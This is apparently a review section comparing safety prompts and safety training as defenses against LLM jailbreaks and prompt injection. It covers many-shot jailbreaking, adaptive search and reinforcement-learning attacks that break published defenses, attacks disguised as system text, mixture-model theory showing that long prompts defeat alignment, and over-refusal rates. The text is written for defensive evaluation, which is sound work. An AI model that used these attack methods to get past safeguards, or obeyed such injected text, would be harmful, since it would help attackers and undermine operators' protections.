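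According to the paper, the stronger prompts did not increase over-refusal, but its detailed results contradict this. Qwen3 0.6B refused an average of 0.3% of the harmless prompts in WildBenign after training with the weakest prompt, and about 24% after training with either stronger prompt. The other two models also refused more on average with the stronger prompts. The rates varied widely with the number of harmless examples in the training data, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

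### How the distilled models held up

Fu and colleagues trained five reasoning models with ThinkSafe and with OPSA, using the same requests, and attacked the original and trained models with four methods on 159 HarmBench behaviors. The figures are the percentages of behaviors for which at least one attempt succeeded, listed in the order original model, ThinkSafe, OPSA. In the persuasion attack, PAP, the attacker rewords the request to sound convincing.

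| Model | Human-written templates | Prefilled opening | Persuasion | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100 / 99.4 / 96.2 | 72.3 / 11.3 / 3.8 | 56.0 / 28.9 / 27.0 | 62.9 / 39.0 / 45.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100 / 100 / 100 | 55.3 / 6.9 / 0 | 54.1 / 30.8 / 11.9 | 52.8 / 31.4 / 25.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 / 90.6 / 61.6 | 21.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 39.0 / 14.5 / 8.8 | 39.0 / 13.8 / 15.7 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 100 / 100 / 96.9 | 76.1 / 26.4 / 7.5 | 65.4 / 49.7 / 47.2 | 67.3 / 53.5 / 43.4 |
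| R1-Distill 8B | 100 / 98.1 / 98.7 | 37.7 / 15.1 / 1.3 | 59.1 / 35.8 / 37.7 | 57.2 / 26.4 / 32.1 |

Both methods made every model harder to jailbreak with prefilled openings, persuasion and PAIR. OPSA did best against prefilled openings, as expected, since its training concentrates on the start of the reply. It did worse than ThinkSafe against PAIR on three of the five models.

The human-written templates still elicited nearly every harmful behavior on four of the five models. On Qwen3 8B after OPSA, a single attempt with a template succeeded 0.7% of the time on average, but an attacker who tried all the templates elicited 61.6% of the behaviors.

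OPSA also refused fewer harmless prompts than ThinkSafe on four of the five models. The exception was Qwen3 1.7B, where OPSA refused 20.8% of WildBenign prompts, compared with 7.6% for ThinkSafe and none for the original model. The same classifier, Llama Guard, filtered ThinkSafe's training examples and judged whether replies to the plain requests were harmful, so the evaluation may miss the same kinds of harmful replies that the filter missed.

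### The comparison that the distillation paper leaves out

Fu and colleagues measured the prompted teacher only on plain HarmBench requests and ran the four jailbreaks only on models without the prompt. Attacking both the prompted teacher and the trained student would be the most direct comparison of prompting with training, because they come from the same model and share the same instruction.

The published figures allow a rough comparison on the plain requests. The original Qwen3 0.6B answered 83.2% of them harmfully, and the prompt changed the response from unsafe to safe on 77.5% of all requests, which leaves about 6%. After OPSA training, the student answered 4.4% harmfully without any prompt. For R1-Distill 1.5B, the same subtraction leaves about 34% for the prompted teacher, compared with 25.0% for the student. By these estimates, training reproduced the prompt's effect and slightly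 exceeded it. The estimates are loose because the two sets of figures must come from somewhat different tests. For Qwen3 1.7B, the prompt's 66.3% flip rate exceeds the 63.0% of requests that the original model answered harmfully.

The teacher also received different prompts for harmful and harmless requests. One stated that the request was harmful and allowed only a refusal, and the other stated that the request was safe. An operator who writes one system prompt for all users does not know which kind of request will arrive, and would need a separate classifier to choose between the two prompts. A fair test would distill a single general safety prompt into the weights and run the same jailbreaks on the prompted model and the distilled one, including multi-turn attacks, where Lowet and Kurzeja found the widest gap between prompts and training.

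## Theory and long-context experiments: how much text it takes to undo each defense

An attacker whose jailbreak fails can try a longer one, and current context windows can hold several novels. A success rate measured at one prompt length doesn't show how much more text a defense forces the attacker to use, or whether a long enough prompt always works. A theory from 2023 predicts that a long enough prompt will always defeat both safety prompts and trained refusal. Later experiments with very long prompts mostly support this prediction, except for one on fine-tuning.

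### The model as a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give each sentence a score B between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) on some behavior, such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the next sentences it might write. They then split the model's distribution over text into an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

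P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

The weight α is the share of the ill-behaved component before any prompt, and safety training is supposed to make it small. Wei and colleagues used a mixture of the same kind in their account of safety demonstrations. The split itself assumes little, since anyone could sort the sources of a model's training text into two piles. The theorems rest on what Wolf and colleagues assume about the piles. P₋ must have an expected score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. The components must also be *β-distinguishable*, which means that after a text s of any number of sentences sampled from P₋,

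E[ D_KL( P₋(· | s) ‖ P₊(· | s) ) ] > β

In other words, each further sentence in the style of P₋ gives, on average, more than β nats of evidence that P₋ is the one writing. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. By Bayes' rule, a prompt s changes the odds on the ill-behaved component like this:

ln(odds after s) = ln( α / (1 − α) ) + ln( P₋(s) / P₊(s) )

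Theorem 1 follows from these assumptions. For any ε > 0, there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) · ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

The proof constructs the prompt s by sampling sentences from P₋. Each sentence adds more than β nats on average to log(P₋(s)/P₊(s)), so at least one sequence of n sentences adds more than βn. Wolf and colleagues also show that the model's expected score differs from that of P₋ by at most 2·((1 − α)/α)·P₊(s)/P₋(s). This gap falls below ε once P₊(s)/P₋(s) is under αε/4, and taking the logarithm of that threshold gives the three terms in the bound.

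The bound depends on α only through its logarithm, so training that made the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer would lengthen the attack by just 6.9/β sentences. The theorem doesn't cover α = 0, but training normally makes bad behavior rare without ruling it out.

### What a safety prompt adds to the bound

A safety prompt at the start of the context is text that favors P₊, so the attacker has to outweigh it. Theorem 2 gives the new length as

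(1/β) · ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ) + (β′/β)·|s₀| + (σ/β)·√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

with probability 1 − δ over the choice of the safety prompt s₀. The theorem as printed has log(1/δ) in the first bracket, but the proof produces log(1/ε). The length |s₀| is also in sentences. β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence for P₊ in a sentence that P₊ writes, and σ limits how much the evidence varies. The final 1 is an opening sentence of bad text from the attacker. Wolf and colleagues need it because they assume only that the components stay distinguishable after a prefix that ends in such a sentence. They also assume that P₊ is always less likely than P₋ to write a bad sentence.

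Under these assumptions, a longer safety prompt requires a proportionally longer attack but never prevents one. The theorem covers only prompts sampled from P₊, which are essentially random well-behaved text. An operator's instruction to refuse harmful requests, or a string found by automated search, could favor P₊ much more strongly than sampled text of the same length. The attacker would then need more text than the formula gives, but still a finite amount if bad sentences keep supplying evidence at the same rate after the prompt.

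Wolf and colleagues extend the argument to conversations and repeated sampling. In a conversation, the model's own refusals favor P₊ just as a safety prompt does, so the attacker has to write extra text in proportion to the length of the model's replies. If the defender samples n replies and sends only the best-behaved one, as Pathmanathan and Huang did with n = 8, the attacker has to write log(n)/β more sentences.

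### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the odds on the ill-behaved component start at 1 to 10,000, and each token of the attack adds 0.1 nats of evidence for it. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so the odds become even after 92 tokens. A safety prompt might add 5 nats on the other side, or further training might lower the starting odds to 1 to 1,000,000:

| | Nats to overcome | Attack tokens to reach even odds |
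|---|---|---|
| No further defense | 9.2 | 92 |
| Safety prompt worth 5 nats | 14.2 | 142 |
| Training to 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 138 |

The safety prompt makes the starting odds 148 times smaller and the training makes them 100 times smaller, yet the attacker needs only about 50 more tokens to overcome either one. Neither defense changes the rate at which the attacker's text raises the log odds, which is 0.1 nats per token. Once the odds are even, another 46 tokens bring them to 100 to 1 in all three cases. Choosing the best of eight replies would add about 21 tokens.

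The constant rate is an assumption, and a defense that lowered it would be far more effective. At 0.01 nats per token, the undefended model would withstand 921 tokens.

### What Wolf and colleagues measured

No one can separate a real model into P₋ and P₊, so Wolf and colleagues built stand-ins. For P₋, they fine-tuned Llama 2 13B chat on statements that display a bad behavior. For P₊, they used the ordinary chat model in one set of measurements. The two behaviors, "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration", came from an existing collection of statements. The measurements therefore cover the opinions and manner a model expresses, not its refusal of harmful requests.

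For agreeableness, the estimates were β ≈ 20, β′ ≈ 30 and σ² ≈ 50, and the two models stayed far apart as the sampled text grew longer. Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 across both behaviors. With ε = 0.05, those ranges give a bound of one to seven sentences.

To test the prediction, they fed the chat model text sampled from a badly behaved model. The chat model's replies turned bad after about three sentences, close to the fitted value of log(1/α)/β. Adding Llama 2's default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

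The result depended on the format of the text as well as its content. In the measurement where the chat model served as P₊, line breaks separated the bad statements, and the model resisted them. It gave in when the separators were the markers that Llama 2 uses to open and close a user's turn. A few sentences of bad text were therefore not enough unless they looked like the turns of a conversation.

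Wolf and colleagues also ran the test on the base version of the model, without chat training, and estimated its β at 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. They conjecture that training generally makes bad behavior rarer but also makes each bad sentence count for more. In the example above, if training lowered the odds to 1 in 1,000,000 and raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 nats per token, the model would reach even odds after 28 tokens, compared with 92 before training. Some of the difference in β could come from the separators, which they also changed because the markers for a user's turn mean nothing to a base model. The base model also wrote bad sentences after a single bad sentence in the prompt, when the chat model still wrote only good ones.

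The assumption that a safety prompt leaves the rate unchanged has been only partly tested. Wolf and colleagues put a neutral passage and one bad sentence before the sampled text and again found β ≈ 20. They did not repeat this with a safety prompt in place of the neutral passage.

They showed that the main argument still holds if the evidence per sentence shrinks slowly enough. If the nth sentence supplies at least β/n^η nats with η below 1, the total still grows without limit, roughly as n^(1−η). With η = 0.5, an attacker who must overcome twice as many nats needs four times as much text. If the evidence shrank faster than 1/n, the total could level off, and a strong enough defense could hold at any length.

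### Many-shot jailbreaking

Long context windows allowed researchers to test these predictions on commercial models. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. According to Anthropic's blog post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (April 2024), the company warned other developers about the attack before publishing it and added protections to its own systems.

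In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues call each example of compliance in the prompt a *shot*. Against Claude 2.0, five shots had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful replies was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. On a test of malevolent personality traits, about 128 shots were enough for all five models they tried, all from 2023: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

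The examples did not have to match the topic of the final question if they were varied enough. Examples about discrimination alone failed to make Claude 2.0 help with deception, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. Adding a second jailbreak to each example reduced the number of shots needed. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded more often against Claude 2.0 than any other method in the benchmark.

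Anil and colleagues measured the attack's strength by the *loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful reply. This number reveals progress long before the model actually complies. In every task it followed a power law in the number of shots n:

loss = C·n^(−a) + K

C sets the initial loss, the exponent a sets how fast extra shots lower it, and K is a floor. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, where C determines the intercept and a determines the slope. Learning from examples on harmless tasks, such as general-knowledge questions, followed the same power law. Many-shot jailbreaking may therefore use the same ability that lets a user teach a model a new format by example, so a defense against it could damage that ability. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples and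 needed fewer shots.

This curve has a different shape from the simple mixture model's. We can compare a mixture that starts 20 nats from compliance and moves one nat closer with each shot with a power law that has C = 20, a = 0.5 and K = 0. For the mixture, we count only the loss that comes from the odds on P₋, which is ln(1 + e^(20 − n)) after n shots.

| Shots | Loss in the mixture | Loss under the power law |
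|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 1.25 |

In the mixture model, the defense works up to some number of shots and then fails abruptly, while under the power law each added shot lowers the loss by less than the one before. Raising the starting loss helps the defender more under the power law. In the mixture model, raising it from 20 to 25 means the attacker needs five more shots. For the power law, suppose the exponent is 0.5 and the model begins to comply when the loss falls to 2. Doubling the starting loss C from 20 to 40 then quadruples the number of shots needed, from (20/2)² = 100 to (40/2)² = 400. Halving the exponent to 0.25 with C at 20 would raise the number to (20/2)⁴ = 10,000. With an exponent of zero, extra shots would have no effect.

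At 125 tokens per shot, doubling C lengthens the attack from 12,500 tokens to 50,000. The longer attack would not fit in a 32,000-token window, but doubling C would hardly protect a model with a million-token window.

### Whether training changes the slope

Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed during standard safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training raised the intercept, so the model was less likely to give a harmful reply when the prompt contained no examples. It did not lower the exponent, so additional examples remained as effective as before.

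They then trained directly against the attack. In one experiment they fine-tuned a model to give harmless replies to prompts with up to ten shots, and tested it with up to 30. In another, they used prompts of the same kind in reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0. Again the intercept rose, while the slope and the floor K stayed about the same. The fine-tuned model had learned to give harmless replies without harmless examples to imitate, but a long run of harmful examples could still lead it to give harmful ones.

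Anil and colleagues note that a higher intercept may be enough to protect a product with a limited context window. But combining many-shot jailbreaking with another attack lowers the intercept, and even a small reduction can mean the attacker needs far fewer shots.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, including attacks with 8 to 65 shots that ended in a proper reply, ordinary conversations, and a few number puzzles to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples. They also tested *input sanitization*, in which the operator removes the markers that separate speakers' turns from a user's message, so an attacker has to invent substitutes, such as a made-up label for the assistant.

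The table gives the slopes of the loss on logarithmic axes. More shots make the harmful reply more likely only when the slope is negative. The fine-tuning data came from the same two sources as the data in the first and last columns, but the test examples were new.

| | Harmful questions (source in training) | Harmful questions (new source) | Harmful questions (another new source) | Insults (source in training) |
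|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.011 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Both | −0.013 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Compared with sanitization alone, fine-tuning removed the downward slope on three of the four datasets and halved it on the fourth. With the longest prompts (48 shots, or 28 for one dataset), the untuned model was highly vulnerable, while the fine-tuned model almost never gave an inappropriate reply. Sanitization alone also stopped the attack on three datasets. Adding sanitization to fine-tuning changed the loss at the longest prompts only a little.

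After this fine-tuning, the model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from OR-Bench than before, and it refused at least as many toxic prompts. Much of the safety training in earlier comparisons instead made models refuse more harmless requests.

The two studies may disagree because they trained on prompts of different lengths. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts of up to ten shots and tested on prompts three times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts as long as any they tested. Their flat slopes show that a model can learn to ignore harmful examples at the lengths it was trained on, but not that it will do so on longer prompts. The studies also used different models, and Llama 3.1 8B is small.

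Ackerman and Panickssery project that on the first dataset the attack would start to work on the fine-tuned model at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They treat this as reassuring because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens. But Llama 3.1's window is 128,000 tokens, so the projected attack would fill only a quarter of it.

The studies also found different effects from sanitization. When Anil and colleagues replaced the usual speaker labels on the insults dataset, the slope hardly changed and the attack seemed to become more effective, perhaps because safety training had never covered the new labels. Ackerman and Panickssery also found no change in slope on insults, but invented labels weakened the attack in their tests. Sanitization takes little effort, but an operator should test it on the model in use.

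### Why the position of a safety prompt matters

In the log-odds example, a safety prompt is worth 5 nats wherever it appears, because the evidence adds up. Order seems to matter more in real models. Anil and colleagues tested two prompt defenses on Claude 2.0 against a 205-shot attack with requests about deception. Putting example refusals before the attack lowered the ASR from 61% to 54%, while putting a written warning both before and after it lowered the ASR to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks. The warning resembles Xie and colleagues' self-reminder. Anil and colleagues left its downsides for harmless users to later work.

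Part of the difference may come from the kind of text rather than its position. Refusals are examples, and 205 examples of compliance can outnumber them, whereas a warning describes the attack and tells the model to resist it. Xie and colleagues had also found that the first half of their reminder alone worked better than the second half alone, though in much shorter prompts.

There are still good reasons to expect text at the end of a long prompt to keep more of its effect than text at the start. Lowet and Kurzeja found that a safety prompt at the start lost its benefit as harmless filler was added between it and the request. Dividing a fixed amount of attention among more tokens would weaken a warning at the end just as much. But a model that gives extra weight to recent text, as a chat model must to answer the latest message, would favor the warning at the end.

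The attack also undermines an earlier warning in a way that filler does not. Each compliant exchange after the warning shows an assistant disregarding it, which adds evidence that the warning is not in force. A warning at the end avoids this because no such exchanges follow it. An operator can add one to every message on its own servers, where an ordinary user cannot write anything after it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a defense called SafeEnd in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. It relies on placement, appending one fixed exchange, a harmful question and a refusal, after the user's request. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro against many-shot jailbreaking, its extension PANDAS, Crescendo and one other attack that works through context. They report that SafeEnd substantially lowers ASR without harming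 general or long-context ability.

They propose that harmful examples act like a temporary round of harmful fine-tuning. To look for this effect in the two open models, they plotted how the internal representation of one harmful request moved as they put more harmful examples before it. With one example, it lay among the representations of harmful requests, which the model refuses. It moved steadily toward those of harmless requests with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and lay among them with 16. In their account, a refusal at the end pushes the representation back.

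The experiment supports the drift, but the mathematics does not fully explain it. Chen and colleagues approximate the shift caused by N examples as

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) · Σᵢ ∇Z · ∇Lᵢ

where Z is the request's representation, Lᵢ is the loss on the ith example, and η is the size of the step. Because the sum is divided by N, this is an average. If the examples are similar, 16 of them should move the representation about as far as one does, unless η grows with N, so the formula does not by itself predict that the attack gets stronger with length.

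The account of the defense has a similar gap. In models like Llama and Qwen, each token's representation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so a refusal placed after the request cannot change the request's representation. It can only affect what the model computes afterward, when it begins its reply. A simpler reason the end is a good place for the refusal is that the model has just read it when it picks its first word, and earlier results showed how much depends on the first few words. Chen and colleagues also hypothesize, but do not derive, that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training makes its effect unusually concentrated.

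The fixed exchange also comes after every harmless request, so operators who adopt SafeEnd should check for over-refusal on their own traffic. Because the text never changes, an attacker who learns it can write requests that account for it.

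## Automated attacks adapted to the defense

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks fixed in advance, or from general-purpose programs such as PAIR, which react to refusals without information about how the defense works. A real attacker can study a defense and look for its weak points. Researchers who do the same have broken both safety prompts and trained defenses.

### What a test on fixed attacks measures

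Let A be all the attacks open to someone with a given level of access and budget, and let F be the smaller set that a researcher tests. For any defense D,

max over a ∈ F of ASR(a, D) ≤ max over a ∈ A of ASR(a, D)

Operators need to know how well a defense holds up against the best available attack, but a benchmark tests only a fixed set of attacks. Its score is an upper bound on robustness because an attacker can also use attacks outside that set. If the best attack in the set succeeds 2% of the time, the defense stops the best available attack at most 98% of the time, and possibly far less often.

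Researchers had already faced this problem with image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it. Nasr and colleagues recount that researchers presented defenses against such images at leading conferences, and variants of simple, known attacks repeatedly broke them. Training on a fixed set of altered images also failed. Only training that generated new alterations as it went made classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of alteration used in training. R2D2, which trained a language model in the same way using GCG, had a similar limit. The resulting model resisted GCG far better than it resisted PAIR.

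Automated attacks that need little compute break image classifiers more reliably than any person can. But automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of compute, and skilled people often do better. A language model that withstands an automated adaptive attack has therefore passed a weaker test than an image classifier that withstands the standard automated attack.

### Propose, score, select, update

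Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores each one by how close the defended system comes to the forbidden behavior, keeps the most promising, and updates the method that produces the next candidates. Because the scores come from the defended system, the search moves toward prompts that get past that defense.

The attack has three automated versions. The gradient version is GCG, which needs the model's weights. The reinforcement learning version starts with a language model that has no safety training and trains it to write attacks that score well. The search version uses a language model to rewrite earlier attempts from a varied pool. A second model grades the results from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would give the search nothing to build on until its first success.

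The attacking program can also learn to exploit the score. In one test, the goal was to make the model print a chosen word. The program earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it but revealed little about the defense. Similarly, a search that uses an automated judge may learn to produce attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

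### Twelve defenses

"The Attacker Moves Second" tested twelve published defenses of four classes, attacking each with the method the researchers thought most likely to work. Nine of the twelve attack success rates (ASRs) below are 90% or more, though the rates originally reported for most of the defenses were near zero.

| Class | Defense | Threat | Automated attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
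| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| | | | Gradient | 96% |
| | Spotlighting | Injection | Search | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | Search | Above 95% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | StruQ | Injection | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | Injection | Search | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI | Injection | Search | 90% |
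| | PromptGuard | Injection | Search | 94% |
| | Model Armor | Injection | Search | 90% |
| | PIGuard | Injection | Search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Injection | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | Injection | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

The two jailbreak defenses, the RPO suffix and Circuit Breakers, are the most relevant to safety prompts and trained refusal. In its original paper, Circuit Breakers held the average attack success rate on HarmBench to 3.8% on Llama 3, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it every time.

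The attacker in these two tests had unusual advantages. The reinforcement learning attack scored its candidates partly by the probability the model assigned to a harmful reply, which ordinary chat users cannot see. The attacking model also received the section of the original paper that explains the defense. The rates of 98% and 100% therefore apply to a well-informed attacker with access to the model's probabilities, and may not hold for an uninformed attacker using only a chat window.

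The remaining prompting and training defenses address prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to ignore instructions in the untrusted text. Most of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar.

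Nasr and colleagues report that AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two prompting defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The search attack raised the rate above 95% for both, and from 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign. In the detailed results, the 1% figure is for a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training. On Gemini 2.5 Pro without that training, the two prompts were weak even against the static attack. Spotlighting lowered its success rate only from 30% to 28%, and Prompt Sandwiching lowered it to 21%.

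The prompting defenses also did not change which kinds of attack worked. Against the trained defenses, the reinforcement learning attacker disguised most of its attempts as text from the system, the source that the instruction hierarchy is supposed to make models trust most.

Nasr and colleagues warn that these numbers are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because each test followed the setup of the defense's original paper. RPO and Circuit Breakers did face the same kind of attack on the same benchmark, but a two-point difference so close to 100% would mean little even in a matched test. The study is strong evidence that neither prompting nor training withstands a determined attacker with good access, but it cannot show which is more resistant.

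### Attacks that follow a model's training

Training a defense produces intermediate versions of the model, which creates a weakness that safety prompts lack. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) use these versions to test a defense before release. An early version still has much of the original model's vulnerability, so an automated search easily finds an attack on it. The search then starts from that attack to find one that works on the next version, and repeats this step until it reaches the finished model.

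With GCG as the search method, this raised success rates from near zero to as high as 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign, a predecessor of MetaSecAlign. The developers of both defenses had tested them with GCG and reported low or near-zero success rates. Those tests ran GCG from its usual starting point, where it usually failed to find the successful attacks that existed.

An outside attacker does not have the intermediate versions, but Yang and colleagues found that someone with the weights of the original and defended models could construct usable approximations by interpolating between the two. Attack strings they found on one model also worked on a separately released, defended model. Both methods matter mostly for open-weight models. The main test measured only whether the model would print a fixed word, so the results show that the trained defense can fail, but are weaker evidence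 of how useful that failure would be to an attacker.

### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that the test system placed in a tool's output. They then watched the model's reasoning and actions and revised their text. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked. They did not know which defenses, if any, were active.

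Researchers compared people with the search program on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a defense and a model. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%, using up to 800 queries per scenario. People as a group also needed fewer queries.

The comparison favored the human participants as a group, however. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once, without restarts, even though its results varied a lot between runs. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A fairer conclusion is that the search was about as good as a strong individual and that many individuals together found what it missed.

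In the competition, the prompting defense Spotlighting raised the share of submissions that succeeded on four of six models and lowered it on two. Prompt Sandwiching, another prompting defense, raised it on three, lowered it on two and left one unchanged. Neither defense had a consistent benefit by this measure, but it is a poor measure of what the best attackers can do, because both beginners and experts submitted attacks and many people sent the same text repeatedly. The competition covered only prompt injection, so it contains no human attempts to jailbreak RPO or Circuit Breakers.

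### What a success rate near 100% leaves out

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether a defense works at all. They argue that a defense is not secure if a few days of computation can break it. This is the usual standard in computer security, where a defender must assume that the attacker knows the system. An operator may also reasonably care how many queries an attack takes. If a jailbreak takes 15 queries, a casual user can find it in an evening, but if it takes 15,000, the operator has a chance to notice the account and close it.

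Standard ASR discards this information, since a success counts the same whether it took one query or the entire budget, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out. It proposes a score that subtracts a discount from each success, and the discount grows with the square of the number of extra steps. The drawback is that a lower score can mean either fewer successes or slower ones. *TRACE* (2026) instead divides the average budget b̄ spent per behavior by the success rate, which gives the cost per successful jailbreak, and then compares the defended model with the undefended one:

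ĉ = b̄ / ASR

DRI = ĉ_defended / ĉ_undefended

Suppose attacks on an undefended model always succeed and take 20 queries on average, and a defense lowers the attack success rate (ASR) to 95% while raising the average to 190 queries. The average number of queries per success rises from 20 to 190/0.95 = 200. The attacker needs ten times as many queries per success, even though the defense looks nearly worthless when measured by ASR.

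Nasr and colleagues did record the number of queries in their AgentDojo tests, and some of the results compare prompting with training on nearly equal terms. MetaSecAlign is a further-trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, and they also tested the two prompting defenses on the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives results for the same benchmark and search attack. The median number of queries covers only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

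| | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries to first success | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defense | 35% | 100% | 14 | 56.7% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 39.2% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 17 | 53.6% |
| MetaSecAlign training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73.2% |

The prompts barely increased the number of queries the attacker needed, while training multiplied it by about 2.6. Training looks like a large improvement against the static attack, at 5% compared with 35%, but against the search it added 23 queries, which a program can send within minutes. The search tried eight candidates per round, so it succeeded in roughly the fifth round instead of the second. The trained model was also the most useful of the four.

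These results are for prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues give no query counts for RPO or Circuit Breakers, so their study does not show whether jailbreaks also take more queries against a trained defense than against a safety prompt. Even the injection comparison covers only one base model, with a single search run per scenario.

### Equal budgets and reusable attacks

Comparing the effort that attacks require means giving them equal budgets, but many studies run each attack at its original settings, according to *Fair ASR* (2026). In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) gave every attack of a given type the same number of queries and sent plain harmful requests under the same limits. They counted a request as successful if any reply to it was harmful. Averaged over six models, plain requests succeeded 22.7% of the time with 5 queries, 30.0% with 15, 34.3% with 36, and 36.8%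 with 80.

Most of that rise comes from weak models. The attack success rate rose from 58% with 5 queries to 98% with 80 on Vicuna, but only from 7% to 11% on GPT-4o and from 5% to 9% on Claude Sonnet 4. With 36 queries, a template that disguises the request succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4. For these stronger models, a better attack mattered much more than more queries. The attacks were not adapted to any defense, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are now old.

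*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a curve to results from a small number of attempts and predicts how many an attacker would need to reach a chosen success rate, such as 90%. Two attacks with similar success rates on the first attempt can need very different numbers of attempts to reach that target, because one gains more from repetition. An operator could run the same estimate on a model with a safety prompt and on one with extra training, and compare the predicted numbers of attempts.

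The number of queries an attacker needs per request also depends on whether the attack text can be reused. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers searched for text that would make Gemini leak private information in many different conversations. Each step of the search took 25 to 50 queries because each candidate was tested on a batch of conversations. On a version of Gemini 2.0 without injection defenses, at least one of three automated attacks found text that worked in over 70% of new conversations in every setting. An attacker can reuse such text without further searching until the developer blocks it, so the average number of search queries per request can be tiny even if the first success took many.

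### Current models and their price

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) ran an automated attack that adapts and branches over several turns of conversation against models including Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2. The attack needed fewer than 1,400 queries per 100 behaviors for the most vulnerable models and more than 24,000 for the resistant ones. These totals include queries to the models that wrote the attacks and judged the replies. They also partly reflect failures, because the attack stops at its first success on a behavior and otherwise uses its full query allowance. Because the models were developed separately, the differences between them cannot show whether training or some other safeguard made the attack need more queries.

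*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports the cost in dollars of jailbreaking the flagship models of four companies. The FAR.AI team assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 known techniques, and an experienced attacker chose 500 more. To count as a *universal jailbreak*, an attack had to work on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, or cyber.

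| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain |

Timm and colleagues describe the expert's yield as roughly ten times that of random attacks. Per attack tried, it was 12 times as high for Grok (77% against 6.3%) and 26 times as high for Gemini (46% against 1.8%). The expert mostly strengthened attacks in the domains where random attacks already did well, so random testing ranked the weak domains correctly but badly understated how weak they were.

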